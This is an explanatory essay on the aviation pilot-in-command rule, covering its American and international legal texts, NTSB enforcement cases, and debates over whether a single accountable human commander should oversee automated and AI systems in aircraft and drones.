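# The pilot in command's final authority as a model for human control of AI

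## What the pilot-in-command rule says and how it is enforced

The pilot in command is the person responsible for the conduct of a flight, with final authority over how to operate the aircraft. European rules on commercial air transport call this person the commander. Neither term means the operator, which is the company or person that runs the flight and, at an airline, employs the pilot. The role exists in civil aviation law around the world and applies to two-seat trainers as well as airliners. The pilot in command can overrule everyone else on board and may break the rules in an emergency, but is also the person the authorities hold accountable afterwards. Some people who want humans to keep control of artificial intelligence would like a similar arrangement for it.

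### The American text

In the United States, the rule is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. As of June 2026, it consists of three short paragraphs in the eCFR, the government's online edition.

Under paragraph (a), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Neither the responsibility nor the authority depends on whether other people have done their jobs.

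Under paragraph (b), a pilot who faces an emergency in flight that requires immediate action may depart from "any rule of this part" to deal with it. "This part" is Part 91, the general operating rules, so paragraph (b) does not excuse breaking rules in other parts, such as those on pilot licensing. The pilot may also deviate only as far as the emergency requires. An engine fire may justify landing without a clearance, but not breaking rules that have no bearing on the fire.

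Under paragraph (c), a pilot who has deviated must send a written report to the Administrator, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), if the Administrator asks for one. Nobody has to approve the deviation beforehand. Commercial pilots face stricter reporting requirements, as Speciale and Venhuizen (2007) explain in *The Pilot in Command and the FARS*. ("FARs" are the Federal Aviation Regulations.) A captain under Part 121, which covers the airlines, must keep air traffic control and the dispatch centre fully informed while using emergency authority, and must report any deviation in writing within ten days of returning to home base, whether or not anyone asks. Under Part 135, which covers smaller commuter and charter carriers, the report is due within ten working days and must include reasons for the deviation.

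Section 1.1 of the same title defines the pilot in command. In the eCFR text, this person has final authority over the flight and is responsible for its safe operation, was designated for the role either beforehand or once the flight was under way, and has whatever category, class and type ratings the flight calls for. (Ratings are entries on a pilot's certificate that cover a kind of aircraft or a particular model.) The words about final authority only repeat section 91.3, so in practice the designation determines who holds the position. Section 1.1 also defines "person" broadly enough to include companies and government bodies, but a company holds no type rating, so the pilot in command must be a licensed human at least where a rating is required.

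Airlines and charter carriers must designate a pilot in command for each flight. Private pilots have more freedom. According to *Who's the Boss*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, two qualified pilots can agree on the ground which of them will command, and one can hand command to the other in the air if the other accepts it. A flight has only one pilot in command at a time, and that person can command the whole flight without touching the controls.

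### From the ship's master to the Tokyo Convention

The pilot in command's role comes from that of a ship's master, whom *International Law of the Shipmaster* defines as the appointed commander of a commercial vessel and the person responsible for it in navigation. Lawyers applied the idea to aircraft early. In a 1928 Daily Mail article, preserved in Papers Past's *Law in the Air*, a barrister wrote that an aircraft's commanding officer had "the complete powers of a captain of a ship at sea".

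That is one lawyer's interpretation in a newspaper, and the treaty texts are better evidence. In October 1910, the British government consolidated its sea rules in an Order in Council, the *Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea and as to Signals of Distress* (1910). Article 27, as printed in The Gazette, required sailors to take account of any special circumstances that made a departure from the rules "necessary in order to avoid immediate danger". Nine years later, the Paris Convention on air navigation repeated that sentence almost word for word in its Annex D. The annex also treated an aircraft moving under its own power on water as a steam-vessel.

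The editorial committee of an earlier draft convention, from 1910, described the traffic rules as absolute, and *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases* (Choi, 2025) concludes that the draft left no room for deviation. If that is right, the drafters of 1919 chose to let pilots depart from the rules, and they borrowed the wording from sailors.

The modern international version is in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards. The current edition, ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), defines the pilot-in-command as the pilot whom the operator, or the owner in private flying, puts in command and charges with the safe conduct of the flight. That pilot is responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", and has final authority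 over the disposition of the aircraft while in command. A state whose rules differ must notify ICAO, but over the high seas the annex applies without exception. The annex separately defines the remote pilot, who flies an aircraft from a station elsewhere.

The commander's power over the people on board, as distinct from the aircraft, comes from the United Nations' *Convention on offences and certain other acts committed on board aircraft* (1963), a treaty signed at Tokyo in September 1963. A commander who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed, or is about to commit, an offence or an act that endangers the flight or good order may take reasonable measures, including restraint. The commander can require the crew to help but can only ask or authorise passengers to do so. The commander may also put the person off at the next landing, or deliver a suspected serious offender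 to the police of the country where the aircraft lands. Article 10 protects everyone who acted in accordance with the Convention, including passengers who helped, from liability for the treatment of the person restrained.

Article 11 requires states to take all appropriate measures to restore control of a hijacked aircraft to "its lawful commander". Under the Convention, then, a commander who loses physical control of the aircraft keeps legal command, and a hijacker at the controls does not acquire it. States later amended the Convention by protocol, replacing the article on restraint but keeping the commander's power to impose it, according to the ICAO text. States have agreed only on particular powers like this one. International attempts to settle the commander's legal position as a whole have failed to reach consensus, according to the publisher's account of *The Aircraft Commander in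 International Air Transportation*.

### Permission or duty in an emergency

The American and international emergency clauses are similar but differ in when they apply and how much they permit. ICAO's clause does not use the word "emergency". It lets a pilot depart from the rules of the air in circumstances that make this "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". That trigger is in some ways wider than the American one, because it covers an aircraft taxiing at an aerodrome as well as one in flight and does not require a sudden event. However, its standard of necessity reads as stricter than the American one, which lets a pilot go as far as the emergency requires. The wording alone is weak evidence of how often the two clauses would lead to different outcomes. A pilot who leaves an assigned altitude to avoid another aircraft would satisfy both.

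Under the European Union's Basic Regulation, by contrast, a pilot in command who faces an emergency must take whatever action he or she considers necessary for safety. Britain has kept this regulation. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in its consultation paper *Aviation autonomy* (2024) that Britain copied EU law into its own as part of leaving the Union, and that changes either side has since made to its version do not affect the other's.

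The difference between "may" and "must" matters when a pilot sees that safety requires departing from the rules but keeps following them. An American pilot who does this has not breached paragraph (b), because it only permits a departure, though the FAA might still bring a charge of careless operation. The European text also leaves the judgement in the moment to the pilot, but it makes acting on that judgement a duty, which this pilot would have failed to carry out.

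### What the captain shares with the dispatcher

An airline captain has final authority but shares some control with a dispatcher, who plans flights from the ground and follows their progress. Under section 121.533, printed in the 2014 edition of the Code as the Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control*, the captain and the dispatcher of a domestic flight are jointly responsible for preflight planning, for delay and for the dispatch release that lets the flight go, so both must be satisfied before it departs. The dispatcher must also cancel or redispatch the flight if either of them thinks that it cannot operate safely as planned.

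The airline is responsible for "operational control", which Section 1.1 defines as authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight. Once the aircraft is under way, the captain commands it and has full control and authority "without limitation" over the other crew members, including those whose jobs the captain isn't certified to do.

In what the regulations call supplemental operations, the captain and the airline's director of operations are jointly responsible for starting, continuing, diverting and terminating a flight. The director may delegate those functions but not responsibility for them. Dispatchers also have their own emergency authority, and the reporting rule that Speciale and Venhuizen quote applies to them as well as to captains.

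A pilot must normally follow air traffic controllers' instructions, but the pilot in command can refuse one that would endanger the flight. AOPA notes that the pilot must then tell the controllers as soon as possible, and that saying "unable to comply" takes about three seconds.

### How the rule works in enforcement cases

The FAA enforces the rule by seeking to suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate. The pilot can contest this before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the case can then go to a federal appeals court. Taken literally, paragraph (a) would make the pilot in command liable for anything that went wrong. The Board has not gone that far, and Speciale and Venhuizen mostly report how it has worked out the limits of the pilot's liability.

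The Board treats a flight instructor as pilot in command on any training flight, however proficient the student. In *Strobel* (1995), during a familiarisation flight with an instructor, an experienced pilot applied full power after touching down, then without warning cut the power and braked hard with 300 feet of runway left. The aircraft went through a fence into a cornfield. The Board held that the instructor had been acting as instructor but refused to hold him strictly liable for the result.

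People who were not in command can also be held liable. Thomas, a business owner, was riding beside an employee who was flying the plane. He worked the radios and called the checklists, and the plane nearly landed with its wheels up. In December 1994 the Board suspended his certificate for fifteen days for his "own behavior", and found it unnecessary to decide whether he was the pilot in command. Speciale and Venhuizen call this decision "problematic at best", because the Board never explained how someone with no legal responsibility for a flight could be guilty of operating it carelessly. Their objection has merit, but it is easy to see why the Board held Thomas responsible, since he had taken on real tasks during the flight.

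The reasonable-reliance defence excuses a pilot in command who relied, with good reason, on someone else to do that person's own task. The Board and its predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Board, developed the defence case by case from the 1950s, and no regulation contains it. In *Lusk* (1973) the Board reasoned that air travel had become so complex that airline captains had to delegate duties without confirming each one, and that they could not be expected to verify every statement from the flight and ground crews.

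*Takacs* (1992) narrowed this a great deal. The Board began from the general rule that the pilot in command is responsible for overall safety. A captain could escape liability for a particular task only if the task was someone else's responsibility, the captain had no independent obligation (for example, under a company manual) or ability to ascertain the information, and the captain had no reason to question the other person's performance.

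The hardest condition to meet is that the captain was unable to check. Two pilots in one cockpit hear the same radio and see the same instruments, so a captain could nearly always have checked. Speciale and Venhuizen omit this condition from their list of the test's ingredients, but it matters in the cases they describe. In *Doren* (1999), the defence failed because the captain had a duty to repeat a clearance aloud and could work out the correct clearance. In *Buboltz* (1993), the captain had reason to doubt the first officer's account of a clearance and an opportunity to check it. In *Jolly* (August 2007), the pilot lost because he had not shown that he was unable to determine whether his co-pilot had complied with an airspace notice.

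One objection to this strictness is that it could make flying less safe. The FAA trains airline crews in crew resource management, which means using everyone and everything available in the cockpit, including by delegating tasks. Speciale and Venhuizen report that safety experts worry that a captain who can never safely rely on a first officer will return to the habits of the 1970s and 1980s, when the first officer was only a backup and everyone assumed the captain was right. The worry is plausible, but it is based on interviews with two people, not on accident data, and the strictness could equally encourage captains to cross-check, which is also good crew practice.

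The Board moved the opposite way on maintenance, which a pilot often cannot check. In 1971 it held an operator responsible for defects that an ordinary walk-around might have missed, even though the aircraft had passed its annual inspection a month before. It was more lenient in *Hanley* (1984). After an inspector found faults in a forty-year-old Beech cargo aircraft, Hanley's employer sent it for repair and assured him that the work was complete. Hanley checked what he could before flying, but the repair station had not done all the work. The Board thought his reliance on the assurance was reasonable and cut a proposed sixty-day suspension to ten days. It still upheld the finding of a violation, which is odd given that the Board itself considered his conduct prudent. In later decisions, the Board settled on the test of whether the pilot knew, or reasonably should have known, that the aircraft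 was unfit to fly.

A pilot may also escape liability when air traffic control was the initiating or principal cause of a deviation, even if the pilot made the original mistake. Pilots read clearances back so that the controller can catch errors. Under *Fromuth and Dworak* (1993), a pilot who innocently mishears a clearance, reads the wrong version back in full and hears no correction is not liable.

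In *Garvey v. NTSB* (1999), a Northwest Airlines captain mistook an instruction meant for an American Airlines flight for his own. He read it back in full, but the American pilot was transmitting at the same moment and the controller never heard him. The NTSB dismissed the case because it was satisfied that the captain had done all he could. The FAA appealed, arguing that the NTSB had to defer to the FAA's reading of its own regulations, under which inattention, carelessness or an unexplained misunderstanding is no excuse. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the FAA and reversed, even though the FAA had developed that reading during the litigation.

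The ruling in *Garvey* relied on a statute that required the Board to follow the FAA's valid interpretations unless they were arbitrary or unlawful. Congress deleted that language in the Pilot's Bill of Rights of 2012, so the ruling no longer has that statutory basis. It is less clear how much deference the FAA's interpretations still receive, because in a 1991 workplace safety case the Supreme Court had separately told courts to prefer the rule-making agency's interpretation to that of the body hearing appeals. The 2012 Act did not change the Board's own tests for reliance and controller error.

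The Board has been more generous about emergencies than the text of section 91.3 might suggest. In *Scott* (1993), it rejected the FAA's argument that an emergency exists only when "immediate" action is required. It had already accepted the emergency defence in *Owen* (1977), where hindsight showed that no abrupt action had been necessary. A pilot also need not have declared an emergency over the radio, though a declaration counts as circumstantial evidence that the emergency was real. However, the Board will not excuse a deviation if the pilot caused the emergency.

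## The case for keeping one human in command

The pilots in the enforcement cases flew the aircraft themselves or relied on other people. Software now does much of the flying. Some people in aviation would let machines take over every task they can do safely, but think one licensed human must keep the final authority and answer for the flight. Pilots' associations argue for this most fully. The Law Commission has reached a similar position on uncrewed aircraft, largely because it wants the law to be clear about who is responsible.

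### What the pilots' associations would let AI do

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents them worldwide. Their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025), would let an AI system offer a pilot options but never a single fixed answer. The system should show how it selected the options and its level of confidence in them. The pilot then picks one, or none, and starts any resulting action. If the AI's output feeds into other automation, the pilot must be able to override that too. After an engine failure over the sea, for instance, the software could rank the nearest airports by weather and runway length, but it could not turn the aircraft towards the top-ranked one.

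The associations' best argument is about liability. If a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear which of them is responsible, and ECA and IFALPA expect that pilots would then choose what protects them from blame over what is best for the flight. A captain might follow a doubtful recommendation because overruling it would be harder to defend afterwards. The associations would avoid this by giving AI no more authority, and so no more liability, than any other aircraft equipment.

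American case law suggests the worry is realistic. The reasonable-reliance defence covers only tasks that belong to another person, and software is not a person with duties of its own. A captain who followed bad advice from a computer would probably have to argue, as pilots do about hidden maintenance faults, that they neither knew nor should have known that something was wrong. That claim would be hard to judge if nobody could trace how the system produced the advice. The associations consider such "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft and want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a system showed the crew at any given time.

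The paper's other main argument is that AI fails badly in unfamiliar situations. Outside the conditions it was designed for, a system may stop responding or invent a solution without any sign that it has done so, whereas an experienced pilot can improvise. This argument is weaker than the one about liability, which would still hold if the software were better than the pilot. The paper offers no accident data to support it, and it could lose force as AI improves.

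The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, a concept paper from August 2025, calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, meaning someone who can put safety first when the airline would prefer to save time or money. European rules on working hours, for example, give the commander authority to deal with crew fatigue. It is hard to see how software could play this part, since the airline would choose it and could replace it. The paper misreads the American rule when it credits paragraph (a) with the power to break rules for safety. That power is in paragraph (b) and applies only in emergencies.

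Both associations have an interest in the outcome, because their members' jobs depend on it. In the joint paper, they also ask for pilots to be paid collectively when companies build AI systems from pilots' flight data. These interests are a reason to look for support from people who are not pilots, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

The associations also concede that pilots who depend too much on automation may neglect their own senses, and the European Cockpit Association warns that they can lose the hands-on skills they need in an emergency. A pilot could therefore formally keep final authority while becoming less able to use it. The joint paper's remedies are training and "calibrated trust", which means relying on a system only as far as its abilities justify. In a separate paper on systems that control an aircraft's flight path and speed, IFALPA wants pilots to stay continuously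 aware of what the automation is doing and to be able to disengage it instantly.

### Where Europe's regulator places the human

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also calls its approach human-centred, but it allows for much more automation than the pilots do. As EASA (2026) explained in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in Kuala Lumpur, its plan for AI has four levels:

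| Level | What the AI does | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No direct interaction with the system |
| 1 | Helps with information or decisions | Receives the help |
| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
| 3 | May run operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

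The pilots' associations would accept level 1. They would reject level 2 wherever the system chooses and acts before a pilot agrees, and level 3 leaves hardly any room for a pilot in command as they understand the role.

EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a new draft of its technical guidance, which covers level 3 for the first time, and opened it to comment for ten weeks.

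EASA supports the pilots on one important point. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, including training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its failures. It suggests that regulators ask whether the role expected of the human is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. It does not answer the second question.

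### A commander with nobody on board

So far, the law has kept the role of pilot in command for aircraft with no pilot on board. In the United States, section 107.19 of Title 14 requires every flight of a small drone under Part 107 to have a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the operation and has final authority over it. Section 91.3 describes the pilot in command in nearly the same words. Section 107.19 also requires the remote pilot in command to be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. Section 91.3 has no such requirement, presumably because a pilot in the cockpit can normally reach the controls.

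International standards are moving in the same direction. In July 2024 ICAO published a new Part IV of Annex 6, on the operation of remotely piloted aircraft. The Law Commission says it applies from 26 November 2026. It covers collision avoidance, emergency procedures, the training and certification of operators, and the radio link through which the pilot controls the aircraft. ICAO's new airworthiness standards for these aircraft were due to apply from the same day. The Commission expects Britain to adopt both.

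In the final report of its review, published on 20 May 2026, the Commission recommends keeping the current British definition of a remote pilot, which includes anyone who oversees an aircraft that flies itself and can step in and change its course at any time. A flight is an autonomous operation only if no remote pilot can intervene. A person who watches an aircraft on a screen and never touches the controls is therefore still its remote pilot. Most of those who responded to this proposal supported it.

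On commercial flights, the remote pilot would also have the commander's responsibilities. The Law Commission worked out what this would mean for passenger aircraft that take off and land vertically, which companies are developing for short trips with up to ten people. The remote pilot would need a licence, and would commit a crime by flying while impaired by drink or drugs. The pilot would have to make sure that the aircraft is airworthy, the luggage is secure and the passengers are wearing seat belts, and refuse anyone drunk enough to endanger the flight.

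The remote pilot could also authorise cabin crew or passengers to restrain someone, as a commander on board can. If nobody could reach the remote pilot, cabin crew could authorise restraint themselves, and passengers could act on their own if safety immediately required it. Operators would have to ensure that passengers can always contact a crew member.

A remote pilot cannot check luggage or seat belts in person. The Commission accepts that remote pilots will rely on ground staff more than other pilots do, and suggests guidance on how much they may delegate and what to do if they doubt a report. It would still hold the remote pilot legally responsible for the checks, because it believes that making one person responsible promotes clarity and therefore safety. That argument is reasonable, but the rule would leave remote pilots in the position of Hanley, the American pilot who accepted an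 assurance about repairs that he could not fully verify. Much would depend on whether British regulators and courts treated such reliance as an excuse.

These are recommendations and not yet law. The Law Commission says it is now for the government to consider them. An interim response was due within six months of publication, by 20 November 2026, and a full response is due within a year.

### One pilot for many aircraft

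Automation lets one person oversee several aircraft at once. British law does not specifically prohibit this outside the lowest-risk category of drone flights, but does not clearly permit it either. The Law Commission leaves the decision to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator. If the CAA authorises such flights, the Commission recommends that the regulations state that one remote pilot can be the pilot of several aircraft at the same time.

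The Commission decided against a legal limit on the number. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, which quotes the full report, more consultees wanted an upper limit than did not, but most of those who wanted one did not want the law to fix a particular number. The Commission thought a fixed figure would be arbitrary and could hold back innovation. The CAA would instead set a limit for each operation it approves.

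The idea of a single human commander is hardest to sustain when one person oversees several aircraft. Someone overseeing ten may be able to intervene in any one of them, but not in four within the same minute, as a sudden storm might require. The definition would still make that person the remote pilot of all ten. Whether he or she really commanded them would depend on how many aircraft the CAA had allowed one person to oversee and how often those aircraft needed help.

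Some people in the industry would prefer a new legal role, the "flight supervisor", for a person who manages multiple aircraft and overrides the automation only in exceptional cases. The Law Commission rejected this for flights in which the person can intervene. It reasoned that a flight supervisor would currently be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot, that keeping the existing term is consistent with current drone regulations and the Chicago Convention, that the existing role is sufficient, and that it is too early to define the new role for every kind of operation.

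The first and last of these reasons are about timing, as the Commission says that more practical experience is needed before the two roles can be distinguished. The third assumes that a pilot's duties suit someone who steps in only occasionally, which is much of what the industry disputes. The reason about consistency is stronger, since the Chicago Convention's rules of the air are written around a pilot in command. A practical argument also supports the Commission. If operators could give staff a title with lighter duties while still letting them take over the aircraft, they would have a reason to do so, and a flight might then have nobody with a commander's full responsibilities.

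In its 2024 consultation paper, the Law Commission pointed out that a remotely piloted aircraft must be able to cope on its own when it loses radio contact with its pilot. Nobody can intervene while contact is lost, so the flight then fits British law's description of an autonomous operation. The final report does not recommend a general change to let aircraft switch between remotely piloted and autonomous flight, because too little is known about how to do so safely. If the government does allow switching, the Commission wants the rules to state who is legally responsible before, during and after each switch.

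### The argument from emergencies

Pilots may break the rules in an emergency, and defenders of the human commander see this as a main reason to have a human in command. The CAA acknowledges in its guidance that every emergency is different, so no list of instructions can cover them all. The Law Commission notes that, under British guidance on sudden loss of cabin pressure, pilots should stay on their assigned route as they descend unless that would endanger the aircraft, in which case they should navigate as they think appropriate.

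The Commission gives two examples of pilots using this kind of judgement. In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost all thrust after birds struck it. The pilot landed on the Hudson River instead of trying to return to the airport, and American investigators concluded that this gave the best chance of a survivable accident. In 2010, a light aircraft came down in the River Derwent after its engine failed over Derbyshire. British investigators thought that a field just beyond the river would have been safer.

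The Commission chose these cases to show that the right decision is not always obvious, but they are not evidence that humans decide better than machines. Software that could recognise a suitable field might have done better at the Derwent. A fair comparison would need to cover many emergencies, including those in which a pilot's improvisation made things worse. Both cases are also mainly about skill in choosing where to land. Permission to break the rules is separate, and the law could give it to a machine whether or not the machine could use it well.

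A better argument for the human commander is that the power to deviate from the rules in an emergency comes with accountability. A pilot who uses it may have to justify the decision afterwards. If an aircraft left its assigned altitude by itself, investigators could have a recording of what happened, but nobody would have made the decision at the time. They would have to look to the people who designed or approved the software, perhaps years earlier, without this emergency in mind.

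In 2024 the Law Commission asked the public whether highly automated and autonomous aircraft should be free to operate outside the rules of the air in an emergency, as pilots are, or should follow a comprehensive set of emergency rules. The Commission thought either approach might be safer overall. Freedom could lead to better outcomes in general, even if the aircraft sometimes chose badly, while detailed rules would make its behaviour more predictable. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because somebody would have to decide in advance which options an aircraft with this freedom could consider and how it should choose between them.

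In an earlier consultation, the Commission and the Scottish Law Commission had asked a similar question about cars, namely whether an automated vehicle should be able to mount the pavement, which is illegal, to avoid an accident. Only 52% of respondents said yes. Supporters thought automated vehicles should have every option a human driver has, while opponents worried about the danger to people outside the vehicle. The two Commissions concluded that hard rules for such situations would be difficult to set, and recommended a forum to discuss how road rules should apply to automated driving.

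The Law Commission has now done much the same for aircraft. It reports that many consultees wanted the rules of the air to change gradually and on the basis of evidence, and that some suggested early work on emergency procedures for automated systems. Its final report recommends a forum of regulators, industry and other airspace users that could propose reforms but not make them, so the choice between freedom and fixed rules remains open.

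For passenger flights with a remote pilot, the Commission would require operators to have procedures for any reasonably foreseeable emergency. Unmanned Airspace reports that it decided against requiring them for emergencies that nobody could foresee, which would be left largely to the remote pilot's judgement. However, a remote pilot may be less able to judge an emergency than a pilot on board. People who responded to the Law Commission about remote driving pointed out that a driver in the vehicle can feel it accelerate and hear changes in the engine, and that a remote driver, who is in no personal danger, may feel detached from the consequences. The Commission thinks remote pilots could face similar difficulties in an emergency.

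## The case that responsibility should follow control

Critics of the pilot-in-command rule argue that automation has taken over much of the pilot's control and left the pilot with all of the responsibility. They want legal duties to fall on whoever controls the automated system, usually a company. Most would still keep a commander on an ordinary airliner.

### Who answered for the autopilot

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) traced how American law dealt with automatic flight. They found that liability mostly stayed with pilots and airlines, rather than shifting to equipment makers, even as the equipment did more of the flying. In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed from Newfoundland to England entirely under automatic control, and Time magazine reported that most of the crew had little to do and passed the time with cards and books.

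In July of the same year, an army Black Widow fighter on autopilot, flying at 220 miles an hour, struck a light aircraft over Wauseon, Ohio, and killed both people in it. The army pilot said he had looked in every direction every fifteen seconds, in which time the fighter would have covered about nine-tenths of a mile. He never saw the other aircraft, and learned of the collision only when he returned to base. In an early ruling, *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal district court in Ohio found that a failure to keep a proper lookout aboard the fighter had caused the collision. It held that those in charge of an aircraft under "robot control" cannot avoid the duty to keep a constant lookout.

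The US government was the defendant in *Brouse* and had to pay just under $20,000 in damages. The duty to look out stayed with the people on board, but their employer paid for the breach. Several of the cases in Elish and Hwang's history also concerned an organisation's liability. In 1968 a California appeals court reversed a verdict for American Airlines in the case of a passenger injured when an autopilot fault caused a sudden manoeuvre. The court held that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable.

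Pilots could also be at fault for leaving the autopilot off. In 1975 a court blamed the pilot of a small aircraft for a crash in a large jet's wake, partly because he had not engaged an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. Manufacturers were harder to hold liable. A suit against the autopilot maker Bendix failed in 1962 because its manual had warned about the switch involved. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft, but that case had good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned, and crashes usually destroy such evidence.

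Elish and Hwang call the human operator a "liability sponge" who takes on liability for actions that many people and machines contributed to. Elish later called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's comparison the human takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

The description fits blame better than money. Airlines and governments often pay the damages, but the pilot faces suspension, and the accident report records the pilot's error. After both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed in 1934, for example, federal investigators gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank. They also found that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used.

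### Whether the pilot can take over

The rule assumes that a pilot can take control back from the automation when it matters. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, questioned this at a conference covered by Aerospace America (2026). She said that under section 91.3 a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome. The pilot must therefore supervise a complicated system and step in quickly when it fails, often in situations that pilots rarely practise. Most automation makes this harder because it cannot detect its own limits and signal for help.

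FAA guidance from 2011 on certifying small aeroplanes allowed pilots three seconds to start correcting an autopilot malfunction after recognising it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures. The figures also exclude the time a pilot takes to recognise the malfunction, which may be the slow part.

The pilots' failure to recognize what was happening contributed heavily to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Brazil to France when ice crystals blocked the tubes that help measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. According to CNN's account of the official French report, which Elish and Hwang quote, the pilots did not know how to react. Within the first minute, their failure to understand the situation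 and the disruption of their teamwork had made each other worse, ending in "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". News coverage led with the pilots' errors and mentioned only later that the tubes on A330s had a known icing problem that nobody had yet fixed.

The pilots of Flight 447 had full legal authority and the autopilot had already disconnected, so they did not lack the right to take over. But one accident is little evidence of how often pilots fail to take over successfully. Pritchett pointed out that roughly 20% of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, and that pilots typically deal with it quietly. Accident statistics leave out those successes. Her figures suggest that pilots usually can take over, and that the main danger is the rare failure that confuses them.

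Defenders of the rule can reply that a named commander has a reason to stay alert. If the army pilot in *Brouse* could have escaped blame by pointing to the autopilot, he would have had less reason to look out of the window. This is a good reply for lapses that effort could prevent, but it is less convincing where the limit is human attention itself. Pritchett called people "poor monitors", citing a National Research Council report from 1951, and the threat of a suspension may do little to keep someone alert after hours of watching a system that almost never fails.

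Another response to the critics is to give pilots back more control instead of relieving them of responsibility. Sharing responsibility with the technology could further erode pilots' skills, and the technology may also handle unexpected situations badly. Pritchett's own proposals also keep the pilot involved. She wants automation that reports what it is doing, describes its strategy in terms a busy pilot can understand, and signals that it needs help as it nears its limits. She would preserve hands-on flying and give the automation dull tasks such as routine radio calls.

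### An AI assistant that mishears a clearance

Handing radio work to an AI would raise a question that the reliance cases have not settled. Suppose an airline installs an AI assistant that listens to the radio and displays each clearance. A controller clears the flight to descend to 11,000 feet, but the assistant displays 10,000. The captain, busy with a checklist, sets 10,000 and acknowledges with only the flight's call sign, so the controller has no chance to catch the mistake. The aircraft descends too far, and the FAA seeks to suspend the captain's certificate.

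Under the *Takacs* test, the captain would first have to show that the task was someone else's responsibility. The assistant is unlikely to count as someone else because, unlike a first officer, it has no duties of its own. The company that made the assistant is a "person" under section 1.1, but its job was to supply a working product. It never took on the task of receiving this flight's clearances.

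The captain would probably lose even if the Board treated the software like a first officer. The clearance came over a radio in the cockpit, and the captain could have listened to it or asked the controller to repeat it. The captain's best argument would be that there was no reason to doubt the assistant, especially if it had been right for months, but *Takacs* requires the other conditions as well. The captain might have done better to read the wrong altitude back in full. If the controller had then failed to correct it, the captain could have tried the defence from *Fromuth and Dworak*, which depends on a human controller's silence and not on the status of the software.

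Holding the captain responsible here is defensible, since a full readback takes a few seconds. But suspending the captain would not repair the assistant. Only its maker or the airline can correct the problem, and until one of them does, the assistant could go on mishearing clearances on other flights.

### Moving the pilot's duties to the operator

The Law Commission has worked out in some detail how the law could place duties on a company in autonomous operations, where no remote pilot can intervene.

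For drone flights in the "specific" category, which need the regulator's authorisation, British law already requires the operator of an autonomous flight to allocate the duties a remote pilot would have had, such as staying within the authorised limits and avoiding collisions. The Law Commission thinks it would be difficult to give such duties to any individual when nobody can act on them during the flight. It recommends turning them into requirements for the aircraft. The operator would have to use an aircraft that can stay within its limits, avoid crewed aircraft, break off a flight that endangers others, follow the operator's procedures and keep away from emergency response work unless the responders give permission.

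A remote pilot meets the duty to avoid collisions by acting during the flight, but the operator of an autonomous drone would have to meet it beforehand, by choosing a suitable aircraft. Checks before take-off would change less. The operator would remain legally responsible for them but could have employees, ground staff or technology carry them out.

The Commission also recommends requiring flight data recorders on autonomous drones and on small autonomous passenger aircraft that take off vertically, to help accident investigators prevent future accidents. Recorders could also preserve evidence of a malfunction, which in the autopilot lawsuits was often lost in the crash.

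Detailed rules for autonomous passenger flights do not exist yet. The Commission describes three ways to allocate the remote pilot's duties on them:

| Who would hold the duties | How it would work |
|---|---|
| The operator | The company could delegate the tasks to people or meet them through technology, such as a sensor that confirms the luggage is secure |
| Cabin and ground crew | Legal responsibility would pass to the staff whom the operator uses |
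| A new "flight supervisor" | One person would be responsible for matters such as pre-flight checks, safety briefings, seat belts and accident reports, but could not intervene in the flight |

Unlike the flight supervisor that some in the industry have proposed, this one could not override the automation.

The Commission thinks there is too much uncertainty for a formal recommendation, but it broadly favours making the operator legally responsible for the safety of the whole operation. Responsibility would then rest with one body, which could still appoint a supervisor to handle the practical tasks. The Commission makes the same argument from clarity for remote pilots. It is more persuasive here, because a flight supervisor with full legal responsibility and no means of intervening would be close to a textbook moral crumple zone.

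### Operator or manufacturer

Blanks, Cook and colleagues, an industry group in the United States, reach a similar conclusion in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM. They separate three ideas that people often confuse. Authority is the power to make decisions, responsibility is the duty to see a task through, and accountability is the obligation to answer for what happened. They would let an operator delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but think only a human or an organisation of humans can be accountable. Pritchett uses "responsibility" for roughly what they call accountability, and agrees that a machine cannot hold it.

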